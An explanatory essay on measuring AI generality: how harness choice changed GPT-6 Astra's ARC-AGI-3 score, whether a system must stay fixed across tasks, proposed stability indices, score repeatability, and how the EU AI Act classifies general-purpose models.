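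Dhar and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for testing on many tasks. When the tasks are a random sample from Q, the bound on the error in predicting average performance over Q shrinks by a factor of about √n for n tasks, so the bound for a hundred tasks would be about a tenth as large as for one. The guarantee covers new tasks only if they come from the same distribution. Testing on a hundred games from one studio can support a good estimate of how a system will do on that studio's next game, but the theorem doesn't extend that estimate to preparing a tax return.

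## How much does the software around a model change its score?

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published two official ARC-AGI-3 scores for the model, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. Both scores are for the same model on the same set of hidden games. A tester who required human-level efficiency would fail Astra on the lower score and probably pass it on the higher one.

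### Two ways to remember a game

A model retains nothing from one request to the next unless the software around it, called the harness, supplies the earlier material. Every move in ARC-AGI-3 takes a new request, so whoever writes the harness has to decide what to include in each request about the game so far.

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface. The model can write notes and carry them through the game. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders can't read. When the conversation gets long, it also replaces older material with a condensed version (compaction).

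ARC Prize tested Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through a problem before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |

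The two headline scores come from different effort levels. The gap between the harnesses is 36 points when both run at maximum effort and 60 points when both run at medium. With the Standard harness, going from medium to maximum effort added 24 points and cut the cost by almost half. ARC Prize explains that Astra finished the games in fewer actions when it reasoned more, so there were fewer requests to pay for. With the adapter, effort barely changed the score, perhaps because it was already close to 100%.

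The best-known comparison with people also depends on the adapter. ARC Prize reported that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. That figure comes from the maximum-effort run with the adapter and covers the levels Astra completed (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). Astra averaged 51.7% fewer moves per level in that run.

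### What the July harness threw away

The dispute began with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored only 7.8% in July. This puzzled OpenAI's researchers, because the model had beaten much longer video games, so they examined some of its attempts. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to two features of the official harness.

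After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and conclusions behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame in these games has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, about 42 frames would reach that limit. In a longer game, the model would no longer see its early experiments with the keys.

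OpenAI then ran Sol with retained reasoning and compaction, as it does in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. The score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48%.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored. The two scores come from different harnesses and different sets of games, because Opus 5 was scored on the semi-private games. With the official harness for both sets, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games but 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

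Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's method. As The Decoder reported, he ruled out harnesses written to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He allowed general settings if the company had not developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and if all customers of its API (the connection through which outside software sends requests to a model) could use them. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but found this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

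### Does the higher score belong to the harness?

*OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) argues that the software around a model does change its score. Its best evidence is that a run with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none" scored 96.7%, 34 points more than Astra scored with the Standard harness at maximum effort. It also reports that, on the 167 combinations of game and effort level solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.66 times as fast.

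The 96.7% shows how much the harness matters, but not that the adapter supplied any skill at playing. With effort set to "none", the model should have had little hidden reasoning to preserve, so most of the benefit in that run probably came from how the adapter keeps the game's history.

OpenAI argues that the Standard harness withholds memory that the product normally has. In a footnote to its launch post, it says that Astra's harness changes two settings to better match real-world performance, and that neither change specifically targets ARC-AGI-3. The human baseline supports OpenAI's argument, because people who play the games remember what they were thinking a moment ago, and ARC Prize tries to give people and AI systems exactly the same testing procedure. A harness that deletes a model's reasoning between moves puts the model at a disadvantage to people. But if every company supplies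 its own memory features, models are tested under less equal conditions, so no single harness is likely to make comparisons fair both between models and with people.

The adapter alone can't explain Astra's result, since Sol reached only 38.3% on the public games with similar features. Astra's 99.9% is 92 points higher than Sol's 7.8%. If the Standard harness worked the same way in July and September, changing the model accounts for 55 of those points (7.8 to 62.7) and changing the harness for the other 37. This split depends on which change is made first. Giving Sol the adapter first would have raised its score by some unknown amount, and the new model would then account for the rest. Both the model and the harness contributed, so Constantin's headline is too strong.

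OpenAI's argument also has a weakness because the product keeps changing. OpenAI concedes in its launch post that compaction can leave out details, such as why an attempted fix failed. The company also introduces an experimental alternative for Codex, in which Astra keeps notes and can search its earlier conversation. A harness that copied this feature might produce a third score.

### What OpenAI claimed and what it revised

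OpenAI's launch post claims that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. Its table lists scores of 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5, with the footnote attached only to Astra's score. A reader who missed the footnote would attribute the whole difference to the models. Constantin writes that the comparison with Sol spread widely without the caveat, including in her own publication, The Next Web.

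OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further at the launch, suggesting that people might look back on Astra as the model with which AGI was created, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize explicitly declined to call it AGI, but its president, Greg Kamradt, described Astra as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark" in a statement for OpenAI's post. That is a reasonable description of the adapter result, but not of the 62.7%.

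Some of the published numbers also changed. Live Science, citing Fortune, reports that a draft for journalists listed a score of 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, while the public page listed 99.9%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, attributed the changes to "benchmaxxing", the practice of rerunning tests with small changes to find the highest score.

ARC Prize's results suggest a simple explanation for this revision. The 98.6% matches the adapter run at maximum effort, the 99.9% matches the one at high effort, and OpenAI's table reports the best score at any effort. Choosing the best of several runs can inflate a model's score, especially when each score comes from a single run, as ARC Prize's do. Here it added 1.3 points, far less than the choice of harness did. OpenAI also changed Astra's rate of false statements on an internal test from 4.2% to 2.0%, then changed it back.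 Constantin counts five revised metrics in all.

### How ARC Prize's rules changed

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the benchmark's rules at its launch in March. The official leaderboard tested every model through its API, with the same instructions and no custom harness. A separate community leaderboard accepted self-reported results from custom harnesses. ARC Prize wanted to measure the model's intelligence without including the human intelligence used to build a system for the test.

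By September, the foundation was reporting results from two harnesses. In its testing policy, it now states that they "answer different evaluation questions" and promises to label them separately. The policy doesn't specify when the Standard harness was introduced in its present form. According to OpenAI, the July harness kept the model's notes with the record of past moves, so they presumably disappeared along with the oldest messages. Under the current definition, the model can keep notes throughout a game. Constantin treats Sol's 7.8% as a Standard score, but it may not come from quite the same software as Astra's 62.7%.

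Similar caution applies to scores from the spring. The Decoder reported 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6 in March, while Buntz gives 0.50% as its score at launch. ARC Prize's revision of the human baseline may explain the difference. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. These scores show that the models made almost no progress with the harness used at the time, but they are weaker evidence of what the same models could have done in products that kept their reasoning.

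Astra's runs also exceeded the $10,000 limit per run in ARC Prize's testing policy. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says it shows only systems that cost less than that. All eight runs in the table cost between $17,332 and $48,090, so enforcing the rule strictly would have kept both of Astra's scores off the leaderboard.

Other companies have caught up since October. ARC Prize lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, all from November. The list's figure for GPT-6, 99.95%, matches the adapter result, so the newer scores may come from adapters too. They are comparable with Astra's 62.7% only if they came from the Standard harness. With three companies above 97%, the list no longer distinguishes the best systems well, though Standard scores might if they are still well below 100%.

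### General and hand-made harnesses

Retaining a model's reasoning could help with almost any long task, but a harness written for one particular game may not help elsewhere. ARC Prize found an extreme case in tests with Duke University. With a hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on the first game with the harness, which shows that it could read the grids and send valid moves, so its low official score did not come mainly from the input format. Its 0% on the second game suggests that the strategy in the harness was specific to the first. A system can therefore nearly master one game with human help and make no progress on the next, though two games are too few to show how often hand-made harnesses fail to transfer.

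A harness can also fall between the two. "The Duck", an entry from Tufa Labs that resembles the Duke harness, won first place in a mid-2026 round of ARC Prize's competition. It converts the state of the game into Python variables, and a small language model then plays by writing and running code. Writing code is a general method, but converting these grids into variables requires knowledge of their format. Chollet's rule for official tests would probably exclude the conversion code, even though it contains no solution to any game.

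Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* makes a stronger claim for a general harness. It reports that Claude Opus 5 completed every level with the company's open-source software, compared with an official score of 30.16%. If this held on hidden games, most of Opus 5's errors would have come from its official set-up. But the company is reporting on its own product, and the two scores may not cover the same games, because outsiders normally have access only to the public games, which they can study before the run.

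The best way to check whether a harness is general is to freeze it and test it on tasks its developers have never seen. OpenAI's two settings do fairly well by this standard. They were already part of its products, they helped Sol on the public games, and similar features helped Astra on the hidden ones. But all of these games come from one benchmark, and OpenAI drew attention to the settings after studying failures on it. A similar gain on unrelated tasks, such as a month of bookkeeping, would be better evidence that the settings are general.

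Some harnesses also start almost empty, and the model fills them. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes one in which the model stores memories, writes reusable skills and revises its own instructions as it plays. In earlier tests on Pokémon games, the harness began with no hand-made tools or knowledge of the game. A tester could credit the system with these additions, as with the tools Astra built for itself.

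### Comparing models and comparing systems

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *“LLM Agent Performance” Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, offer a way to sort out the Astra dispute. They ask testers to state two things before running a test. The first is the candidate boundary, which is what is competing, either a model or a complete system with its own instructions, memory and tools. The second is the condition policy, which is whether everything outside that boundary stays fixed or varies in a planned way.

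To compare models, a tester runs each one in the same harness with the same resource limits. To compare complete systems, the tester fixes the tasks, scoring and resource limits, and lets each developer choose the rest. Zhu and colleagues liken the two comparisons to testing an engine on a bench and racing a car on a track. Both give valid measurements, but a fast lap doesn't prove that the car has the best engine. The tester can also vary the outside conditions to see whether either result holds up.

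By this distinction, Astra's 62.7% belongs in a comparison of models and its 99.9% in a comparison of systems. Live Science reports the objection that rival developers can't use OpenAI's adapter. That would make a comparison of models unfair, but it matters much less in a comparison of systems, as long as rivals can use their own adapters.

A shared harness isn't necessarily neutral, as Zhu and colleagues concede. According to The Decoder, one dispute in July was over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of OpenAI connection that lacked features Anthropic's already offered. If it had, Sol and Opus 5 were not tested on equal terms, even though ARC Prize meant to treat them alike. When the common harness is one company's product, a rival's model may do badly simply because it is poorly compatible with that product.

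Testing every model in every harness helps to separate these effects. The scores below are invented.

| | Shared harness | Company B's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Company A's model | 60 | 65 |
| Company B's model | 50 | 80 |

Model A beats model B by 10 points in the shared harness but loses by 15 in company B's, because the change of harness adds 5 points to model A's score and 30 to model B's. Neither the gap between the models nor the effect of the harness is fixed. If the companies published only the 60 and the 80, readers would see a 20-point lead for model B but couldn't tell how much of it came from the model and how much from the harness.

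Zhu and colleagues describe several studies that use designs of this kind. *General Agent Evaluation*, by Elron Bandel and colleagues (2026), tests combinations of agent architectures and underlying models in multiple environments, so two agents built on the same model can be compared, as can two models inside the same agent. *Harness-Bench* tests combinations of models and harnesses under the same external conditions, and the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* varies models, harnesses and benchmarks. The range of environments is especially important for a claim about generality, because a harness that helped every model in one environment and none elsewhere would have the same limitation as the Duke harness.

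Smaller details can also affect the score. ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Agent* explains that its harness accepts a move either as ordinary text containing the name of an action or in a structured format. A stricter harness might reject a good move because of how the model wrote it. If each move had a 1% chance of being rejected this way, only about 37% of 100-move games would finish without a rejection (0.99¹⁰⁰). Zhu and colleagues note that the same weights can produce different outputs when different software runs them. A small difference early in a task can change everything the model sees afterwards. A safety filter may also block a request before the model receives it, and a simple scoring program would count this as the model's failure.

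Zhu and colleagues recommend running some models in both the old and new versions of a benchmark's harness when it changes, on the same tasks where possible. ARC Prize could do this with Sol, Opus 5 and Astra in the July and September harnesses. If all three gained about the same amount and kept their order, readers could treat the old and new scores as a linked series. That outcome is far from certain, because OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and a harness that discards it may lower their scores more than those of other companies' models.

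## Must the system stay the same across tasks and over time?

Marten, the invented system, scored 70 on long-term memory when engineers switched on a special note-taking set-up, and 58 with its ordinary one. The 70 doesn't count under architectural stability, which requires that nobody retrain, rebuild or reconfigure a system between tasks. A tester can hold some parts of a system fixed while others vary, so the requirement breaks down into four conditions.

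| Condition | What has to stay fixed | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Same design | The type of network, the learning method and its settings | Building a different kind of program for each task |
| Same weights | The numbers that training produced | Training a separate copy for each task |
| Same prompt and harness | Instructions, tools and memory features | Switching on a special set-up for one task |
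| Same version throughout | Everything the developer controls, from the first test item to the last | Replacing the system halfway through the test |

The version condition is about time, while the other three are about tasks. For example, a company could use one model for every task on Monday and a different one for every task on Friday.

None of these conditions requires any ability, and a pocket calculator meets all four. They matter because they let a tester attribute all the scores to one system.

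### A fixed architecture with changing contents

Cognitive scientists developed a similar idea about the human mind long before language models. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989), in *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, define an architecture as the fixed structure within which the mind does its processing. They took the idea from computers, whose hardware stays the same while the programs in memory change, so one machine can keep an inventory, play a game and edit a manuscript. In *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), Newell argued that psychologists should look for a single theory of this kind for the whole mind. *Thoughts on Architecture* (2023) cites a definition of an architecture as a hypothesis about the fixed structures and processes that together produce a mind, whether natural or artificial.

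Newell's fixed architecture has to support learning, which changes the contents of memory but not the mechanisms that store and use them. Newell and colleagues list ten requirements that shape the human architecture, and one is that people learn from their environment "not occasionally but continuously and not a little but a lot". They compare experience to water that never stops flowing into a bathtub, so the mind has to process it about as fast as it arrives.

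What counts as fixed, however, depends on the level of description. *A Gentle Introduction to Soar, an Architecture for Human Cognition* (Lehman, Laird and Rosenbloom, 1996) sums up the idea as "behavior = architecture × content" and illustrates it with a word processor. When someone writes a book chapter, the word processor is the fixed architecture and the chapter is the content, but at the level of the computer, the word processor is itself content because it is one of many programs the computer could run.

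A language model has similar levels. During training, the network design is the architecture and the weights are the content. Once training ends, the weights become the architecture and the context window holds the content. Retraining therefore breaks the stability of the trained model but not of the design, so a tester can't use Newell's distinction to decide whether a retrained system counts as stable.

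The verdict can depend on whether a test judges the trained model or its underlying architecture. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) applies the Newell test, a set of criteria for theories of the mind that John Anderson and Christian Lebiere published in 2003, to Centaur, a language model further trained to predict people's behaviour in psychology experiments. It judges Centaur as a fixed system separately from the transformer, the kind of network on which most language models are based, and finds that the distinction matters for most of the criteria. Learning is one example, because a transformer can learn a great deal in training, but a finished model with fixed weights keeps nothing from later conversations.

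### Three systems from games and robotics

The conditions came apart in practice in three well-known systems that learned games and control tasks.

DQN, which DeepMind presented in 2015, learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen and the score. The design and settings were the same for every game, apart from the number of possible moves, but DeepMind trained a separate network from scratch for each game.

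Gato, which DeepMind presented in 2022, used one set of weights for 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images and stacking blocks with a robot arm. It learned mostly by imitating recordings of other systems, many of them specialists. For the control tasks, DeepMind normally began each test by prompting Gato with a successful demonstration of the task, so the prompt changed from task to task while the weights stayed the same.

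DreamerV3, from 2023, returned to training separately on each task, but it used the same settings for more than 150 tasks, from simulated robots to Minecraft. This was an advance because engineers often spend a long time adjusting a learning method's settings to a new problem, and a good score then partly reflects their work.

| System | Design and settings | Weights | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Same | Separate for each game | None |
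| Gato | Same | Same | A demonstration of the task |
| DreamerV3 | Same | Separate for each task | None |
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | Same | Same | The same general instructions for every game |

DQN and DreamerV3 are evidence that a learning method is general. Gato is evidence that one trained network can have many skills, though its builders chose the tasks in advance.

Current general models have made the condition on weights much easier to meet, because developers train one large model and users tell it what to do in ordinary language. Astra played the 55 hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 without separate training or a demonstration for each game. Testers now argue mainly about the harness, as they did over Astra's two scores, and about which version of a product they tested.

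But these models usually keep the same weights between tasks because they have no means of changing them. Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only during training or from what is in their context window. Such systems meet the condition on weights automatically, and their stability is partly a side effect of their inability to learn in any other way.

### How can a system learn and stay the same?

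A ban on all change would exclude any system that stores what it learns in its weights. It would also exclude people, because someone who answers a hundred questions remembers some of them and may get better at the later ones.

A rule that allowed any change would be just as bad. Marten's engineers could train it on mathematics before the mathematics test, then swap in weights trained on visual puzzles before the puzzle test. The results would then measure the engineers' skill at preparing for tests.

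The obvious compromise is to let the system change itself through its own experience but forbid people from changing it for a particular task. In Newell's terms, the learning method stays fixed and the contents may change.

This rule needs an addition, because DQN would otherwise satisfy it. Nobody adjusted DQN's learning method between games, and each network changed only through its own play. But DQN used a separate network for each of the 49 games. To show that one system can play them all, a single network would have to learn the games one after another, without anyone resetting it, and still be able to play the early ones at the end.

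That is much harder, because new training can overwrite old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The invented scores below are for a network that learns three games one after another.

| | Game A | Game B | Game C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After learning A | 80 | | |
| After learning B | 55 | 82 | |
| After learning C | 35 | 60 | 81 |

The network averages 81 if the tester scores each game straight after practice, but 59 if the tester scores all three at the end. Only the 59 describes a system that exists at one time, because the 81 combines scores from different stages of training.

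*SEA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents meant to improve through use, tests how far experience reduces an agent's token consumption, whether learning carries over to other tasks, whether the agent retains it after interfering work, and how quickly the agent learns compared with how quickly it forgets. An agent called GA came first overall, followed by Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw and Hermes, although some of Hermes's tests were incomplete. The learning measures are useful but limited, since an agent can come to use fewer tokens without becoming able to do anything new.

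### Cases between learning and engineering

Automatic fine-tuning is a hard case for the compromise. Suppose that every night, without an engineer's involvement, a company's software collects the requests Marten handled badly, trains Marten on better answers and puts the new weights into service. This resembles learning from experience if the better answers come from Marten's own later attempts. If contractors write them, people are supplying the missing ability, although teachers do the same for their pupils.

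The tester can look at when the company set up the training process and how the process selects what to train on. The process is a reasonable candidate for part of the system if it was running before anyone chose the test and treats every kind of task alike. Buying a million mathematics problems whenever the mathematics score drops is test preparation, even if the purchase is automated.

Unlike a person, a commercial system also runs as many copies at once. If the nightly process pools what all the copies experience, Marten could take a test on Tuesday after training on the same questions, which another tester had asked on Monday. In some sense it would have learned them from its own experience, but the questions would no longer be new to it.

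Marten may deserve credit for tools it writes for itself, as Astra did for those it built during the games. But suppose Marten has access to training software and uses it to build one network for chess, another for translation and a third for tax. Without any person rebuilding it, Marten would have turned itself into the bundle of specialists that the single-system requirement is meant to exclude. The tester would have to check both at the start and at the end of the test whether the parts work together.

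The difficulty with saved notes is deciding when they may begin. Marten could start the test with an empty file or with a thousand pages it wrote while practising on last year's version. Marten would have written all the notes in either case, but the thousand pages would give it an advantage that people in the human baseline would have only if they had practised too. It also matters whether a user has corrected any entries, because those corrections are partly the user's work.

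The compromise is therefore a useful guide, but it is not always clear who or what made a change. A tester can reduce this uncertainty by recording what the system contains at the start and logging every later change, including its source and the task it was made for.

The tester can also run two copies of Marten through the same 400 tasks in the same random order. One copy keeps what it learns, and the tester resets the other, the frozen copy, to its starting state before every task. Suppose both score 60% on the first hundred tasks, but on the last hundred the learning copy scores 73% and the frozen copy 61%. The 12-point difference measures the benefit of learning during the test, and the frozen copy's scores show what Marten could do at the start. People can't be reset, so the learning copy gives the fairer comparison with a human baseline. Its result may depend on the order of the tasks,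 so the tester should try several orders.

### The Cluster Stability Index

*From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) makes the most detailed proposal for measuring stability. It responds to the CHC-based test of Hendrycks and colleagues, which measures a system only once. Reynolds regards general intelligence as a set of abilities together with the mechanisms that keep them in place under strain, and compares it to a biological species, whose members share many traits because of mechanisms such as reproduction and common ancestry.

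The proposal has three indices, each running from 0 to 1. The Profile Stability Index (pCSI) measures whether a system keeps its pattern of strengths and weaknesses. The tester runs the ten-domain test under normal conditions and repeats it under others, such as after a delay of 24 hours, 72 hours or seven days, with most of the context window disabled, or with reworded questions. For each changed condition, the tester calculates the correlation between the ten old scores and the ten new ones. The index is

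pCSI = (1 + r̄) / 2,

where r̄ is the average correlation. (To average the correlations properly, the tester first converts each one with the function artanh, then converts the mean back with tanh.)

The Durable Learning Index (dCSI) measures memory. The tester teaches the system new facts, procedures and concepts, tests them at once, and tests them again after each delay, in a new session with no tools and no earlier conversation. For each item and delay, retention is

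score after the delay / score straight after teaching, up to a maximum of 1,

and dCSI is the average over all items and delays.

The Error-Decay Index (eCSI) measures self-correction. The system gets several attempts at a task, typically five, with a little feedback after each. If its error rate starts at e₁ and ends at e₅, then

eCSI = (e₁ − e₅) / e₁ × (1 − B),

where B is the share of all the movement in the error rate that went in the wrong direction. Suppose the error rates are 0.8, 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The net improvement is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. The error rate moved by 0.8 in total, of which 0.1 was upwards, so B is 0.125 and eCSI is about 0.66. If the system ends with more errors than it began with, it gets 0.

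The combined Cluster Stability Index is the geometric mean of the three:

CSI = (pCSI × dCSI × eCSI)^(1/3).

A system that scores 0.9 for its profile, 0.9 for self-correction and 0.2 for durable learning gets about 0.54 overall, compared with 0.67 under a plain average.

The protocol also makes cheating harder. Testers register the types of changed conditions in advance, pick the actual conditions at random, and publish the random seeds only afterwards. A developer knows there will be a delay or a damaged database but can't prepare for a particular one.

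### Do the indices measure stability?

Every score in Reynolds's paper is illustrative, and nobody appears to have published these indices for a real system. The formulas also have several problems.

The profile index (pCSI) can miss a large drop in a single ability. Marten's five scores with tools and its five without them have a correlation of about 0.71, which gives a pCSI of 0.85, and Reynolds suggests that a value of 0.85 or more indicates a robust profile. Yet Marten lost 50 of its 70 points for memory. The index stays high because memory was already one of Marten's weaker abilities.

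Reynolds recognises that the correlation stays perfect even if every score falls by half, and so recommends that testers also report the ratio of the new average to the old one. For Marten, that ratio is 67.0 / 83.4, or 0.80, which does not reveal the collapse either. A separate test of tools would catch it by comparing performance with full, degraded and no tools. Under that test, a tool counts as a real extension of an ability only if each step lowers the score by fewer than 20 points, so a total drop of 50 points would fail.

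The scale is also misleading at the lower end. A new profile unrelated to the old one gives a correlation of 0 and a pCSI of 0.5, which Reynolds describes as only "halfway to random reorganization". The formula also gives no result for a system with exactly the same score in all ten domains, because there is no pattern to correlate, although a test of generality is presumably meant to identify such balanced systems.

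Durable learning is a more promising measure, but the formula can count old knowledge as retention. Suppose a system scores 0.6 on a topic before anyone teaches it, 0.9 straight after teaching and 0.6 again a week later. It has kept none of what it learned, yet its retention is 0.6 / 0.9, or 0.67. Reynolds proposes leaving out topics on which the system starts above 0.95, but that would not exclude this one. It would be better to divide the remaining gain by the original gain, which here gives (0.6 − 0.6) / (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.

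The index also doesn't account for false memories. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) outlines a Cognitive Persistence Index that would combine retention over time with memory precision and recall. If a system learns ten facts about a customer and later lists twelve, eight of them correct, its recall is 80% but its precision is only 67%. The Cognitive Persistence Index is even further from use because the paper doesn't specify how to combine these measures.

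Self-correction can be easy to fake. On a question with four possible answers, a system that guesses and crosses off each wrong guess is certain to be right by the fourth attempt. Its average error rates over five attempts are 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0 and 0, so its eCSI is 1, the maximum. The index needs tasks with open-ended answers, or feedback that doesn't let the system rule out wrong answers one by one.

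The thresholds may also be too strict for people. Reynolds suggests, as a template, requiring a CSI above 0.9 for a "general-purpose" designation, but also estimates that people reduce their errors by 30 to 50% over three to five attempts. Somebody who halves their errors has an eCSI of at most 0.5. Even with perfect scores on the other two indices, that person's CSI would be at most 0.5^(1/3), or 0.79.

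A more basic difficulty is that a delay does not change a frozen model. Reynolds imagines a model that scores 70% on reasoning and then, 24 hours later, scores 30% on similar problems in a new session. If both sessions start with an empty context window, a frozen model is the same on the second day as on the first, so a large drop must have another cause, such as different problems or a new version of the model.

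This matters for one of Reynolds's predictions, that models with poor durable learning will lose more of their reasoning ability over 72 hours than models with good durable learning. A frozen model with no memory store should score close to 0 for durable learning and still reason as well after 72 hours as it did at the start. If so, the prediction fails by Reynolds's own standard, at least for problems that don't depend on earlier sessions. Reasoning and lasting memory may be less closely connected in language models than in people.

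Reynolds's suggested weights for the ten domains don't make up for missing memory either. They are meant to give more weight to abilities that others depend on, with long-term storage as a leading example, but they lower storage's weight from 10% to 7%. The overall score of GPT-5, which scored zero for storage, would rise from 57% to 64%.

Separating the three indices is still valuable. A frozen model can keep a steady profile and correct itself within a conversation, but it can't retain a new fact in a fresh session with no tools. Durable learning is thus the only one of the three that requires the system to change, so a tester who adopted it could not also forbid all change.

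### Can anyone repeat the result?

Even an unchanged system may score differently when retested, because language models usually choose each token partly at random. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists outside services and the scoring method as other sources of randomness, and criticises the common practice of reporting a single run.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of repeatability. Sampling stability is agreement between repeated runs of the same prompt, and perturbation stability is agreement between versions of the prompt that differ only in irrelevant details. A developer can improve sampling stability by making the model's output less random, but the model may still give a different answer when a customer in the prompt is called Maria instead of Anna.

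An average can hide large differences in reliability. Suppose one system always succeeds at half of the tasks and always fails at the rest, while another succeeds at every task half of the time. Both average 50%. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* proposes reporting the intraclass correlation coefficient, which in this setting is

variation between tasks / (variation between tasks + variation between runs of the same task).

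It is 1 for the first system and 0 for the second. A claim about generality should distinguish the two systems, because one has clear gaps in its range and the other covers everything unreliably.

*Ask Now, Use Later* (2026), a benchmark for long-running agents, repeated its tests of four versions of an agent three times on each of two models. The standard deviations of the scores ranged from 0.19 to 2.83 points. The basic version was at least 62.7 points behind the best one in every rerun on both models, but the order of closely matched versions could change. With Gemini 3 Flash Preview, two of the other versions were within about four points of each other, and each led in two of the four runs, counting the original.

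The results for the other model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, are harder to explain. One version of the agent scored 26.5 originally and between 30.6 and 32.9 in the reruns. Another scored 93.0 originally and between 87.8 and 89.2 in the reruns. Both original scores are well outside the range of the reruns. Three reruns may have been too few to show the full chance variation, or something in the model or the set-up may have changed in between, but we can't determine which from the scores alone.

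This is why unannounced updates are a problem. Outside testers usually reach a commercial model through its developer's service, and the developer can change the weights, the instructions or the safety filters without changing the product's name. OpenAI, for example, kept training GPT-5's router after launch. If a test takes three weeks, the mathematics and memory scores may come from different systems.

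A dated model version helps if the developer guarantees that it will not change, but the guarantee may cover only the weights. Testers can also repeat a fixed set of questions at the start, middle and end of the test. This detects large changes more easily than small ones. With 200 questions and a score of about 80%, two runs could differ by up to about 8 points by chance, so a 5-point drop would be weak evidence of a change. Repeating the questions also reveals them to the developer.

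Delayed tests of learning are especially vulnerable to updates. If Marten forgets a fact after seven days, the cause may be poor memory or an update that erased the fact. The tester can teach a second copy the same fact on the seventh day and test it immediately. If the second copy also fails, an update may have damaged Marten's ability to learn the fact. If it succeeds, Marten can still learn but forgot what it was taught earlier, and only the developer's records can show whether an update was the cause.

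## How do laws and contracts decide that a system is general?

Researchers can publish several scores and let readers judge whether a system is general, but a law or contract needs a yes-or-no answer when a company's duties or payments depend on it. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose AI models are general enough, and for years an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft made payments and access to technology depend on the arrival of AGI.

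### The definition in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into a variety of other products. The definition does not compare models with people, so a model can qualify while being far from AGI. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, the research organisation Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the size threshold that the EU adopted in July 2025, and another 126 that might be above it.

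A company that puts such a model on the EU market must document it, inform the firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission enforces these rules and since August 2026 has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Act's *Recital 97*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, separates general-purpose models from AI systems for legal certainty. Whether a model counts as general therefore depends on the model itself, regardless of the harness or tools a product adds. GPT-6 Astra would be classified the same way with either of the harnesses that gave it such different scores on ARC-AGI-3. A product that sent each request to one of fifty narrow models could handle a wide range of tasks without containing a general-purpose model. Its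 maker would have none of the duties above, although the Act's separate rules for AI systems might still apply.

### A threshold in place of a test

The Act doesn't specify how wide a range has to be. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) rule out a list of required tasks as unfeasible, because the models and their uses vary too much. They offer an "indicative criterion" with two parts:

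- Training the model took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.
- The model can generate language, as text or speech, or can generate images or video from text.

For many large language models, a company can estimate the training compute as

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data, counting repeats. The 6 stands for about two operations per parameter to process each token and four to work out how to adjust the weights.

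Suppose Marten's model has 8 billion parameters and its makers trained it on 5 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. It also generates text, so it meets the criterion. A smaller version with 2 billion parameters, trained on the same text, would use only 6 × 10²² FLOP, which is too little to meet the criterion.

The criterion has exceptions. A model that can do only a narrow set of tasks is outside the definition even if it meets the criterion. The definition also covers a model that fails the criterion but can do a wide range of tasks, so the smaller Marten might still qualify.

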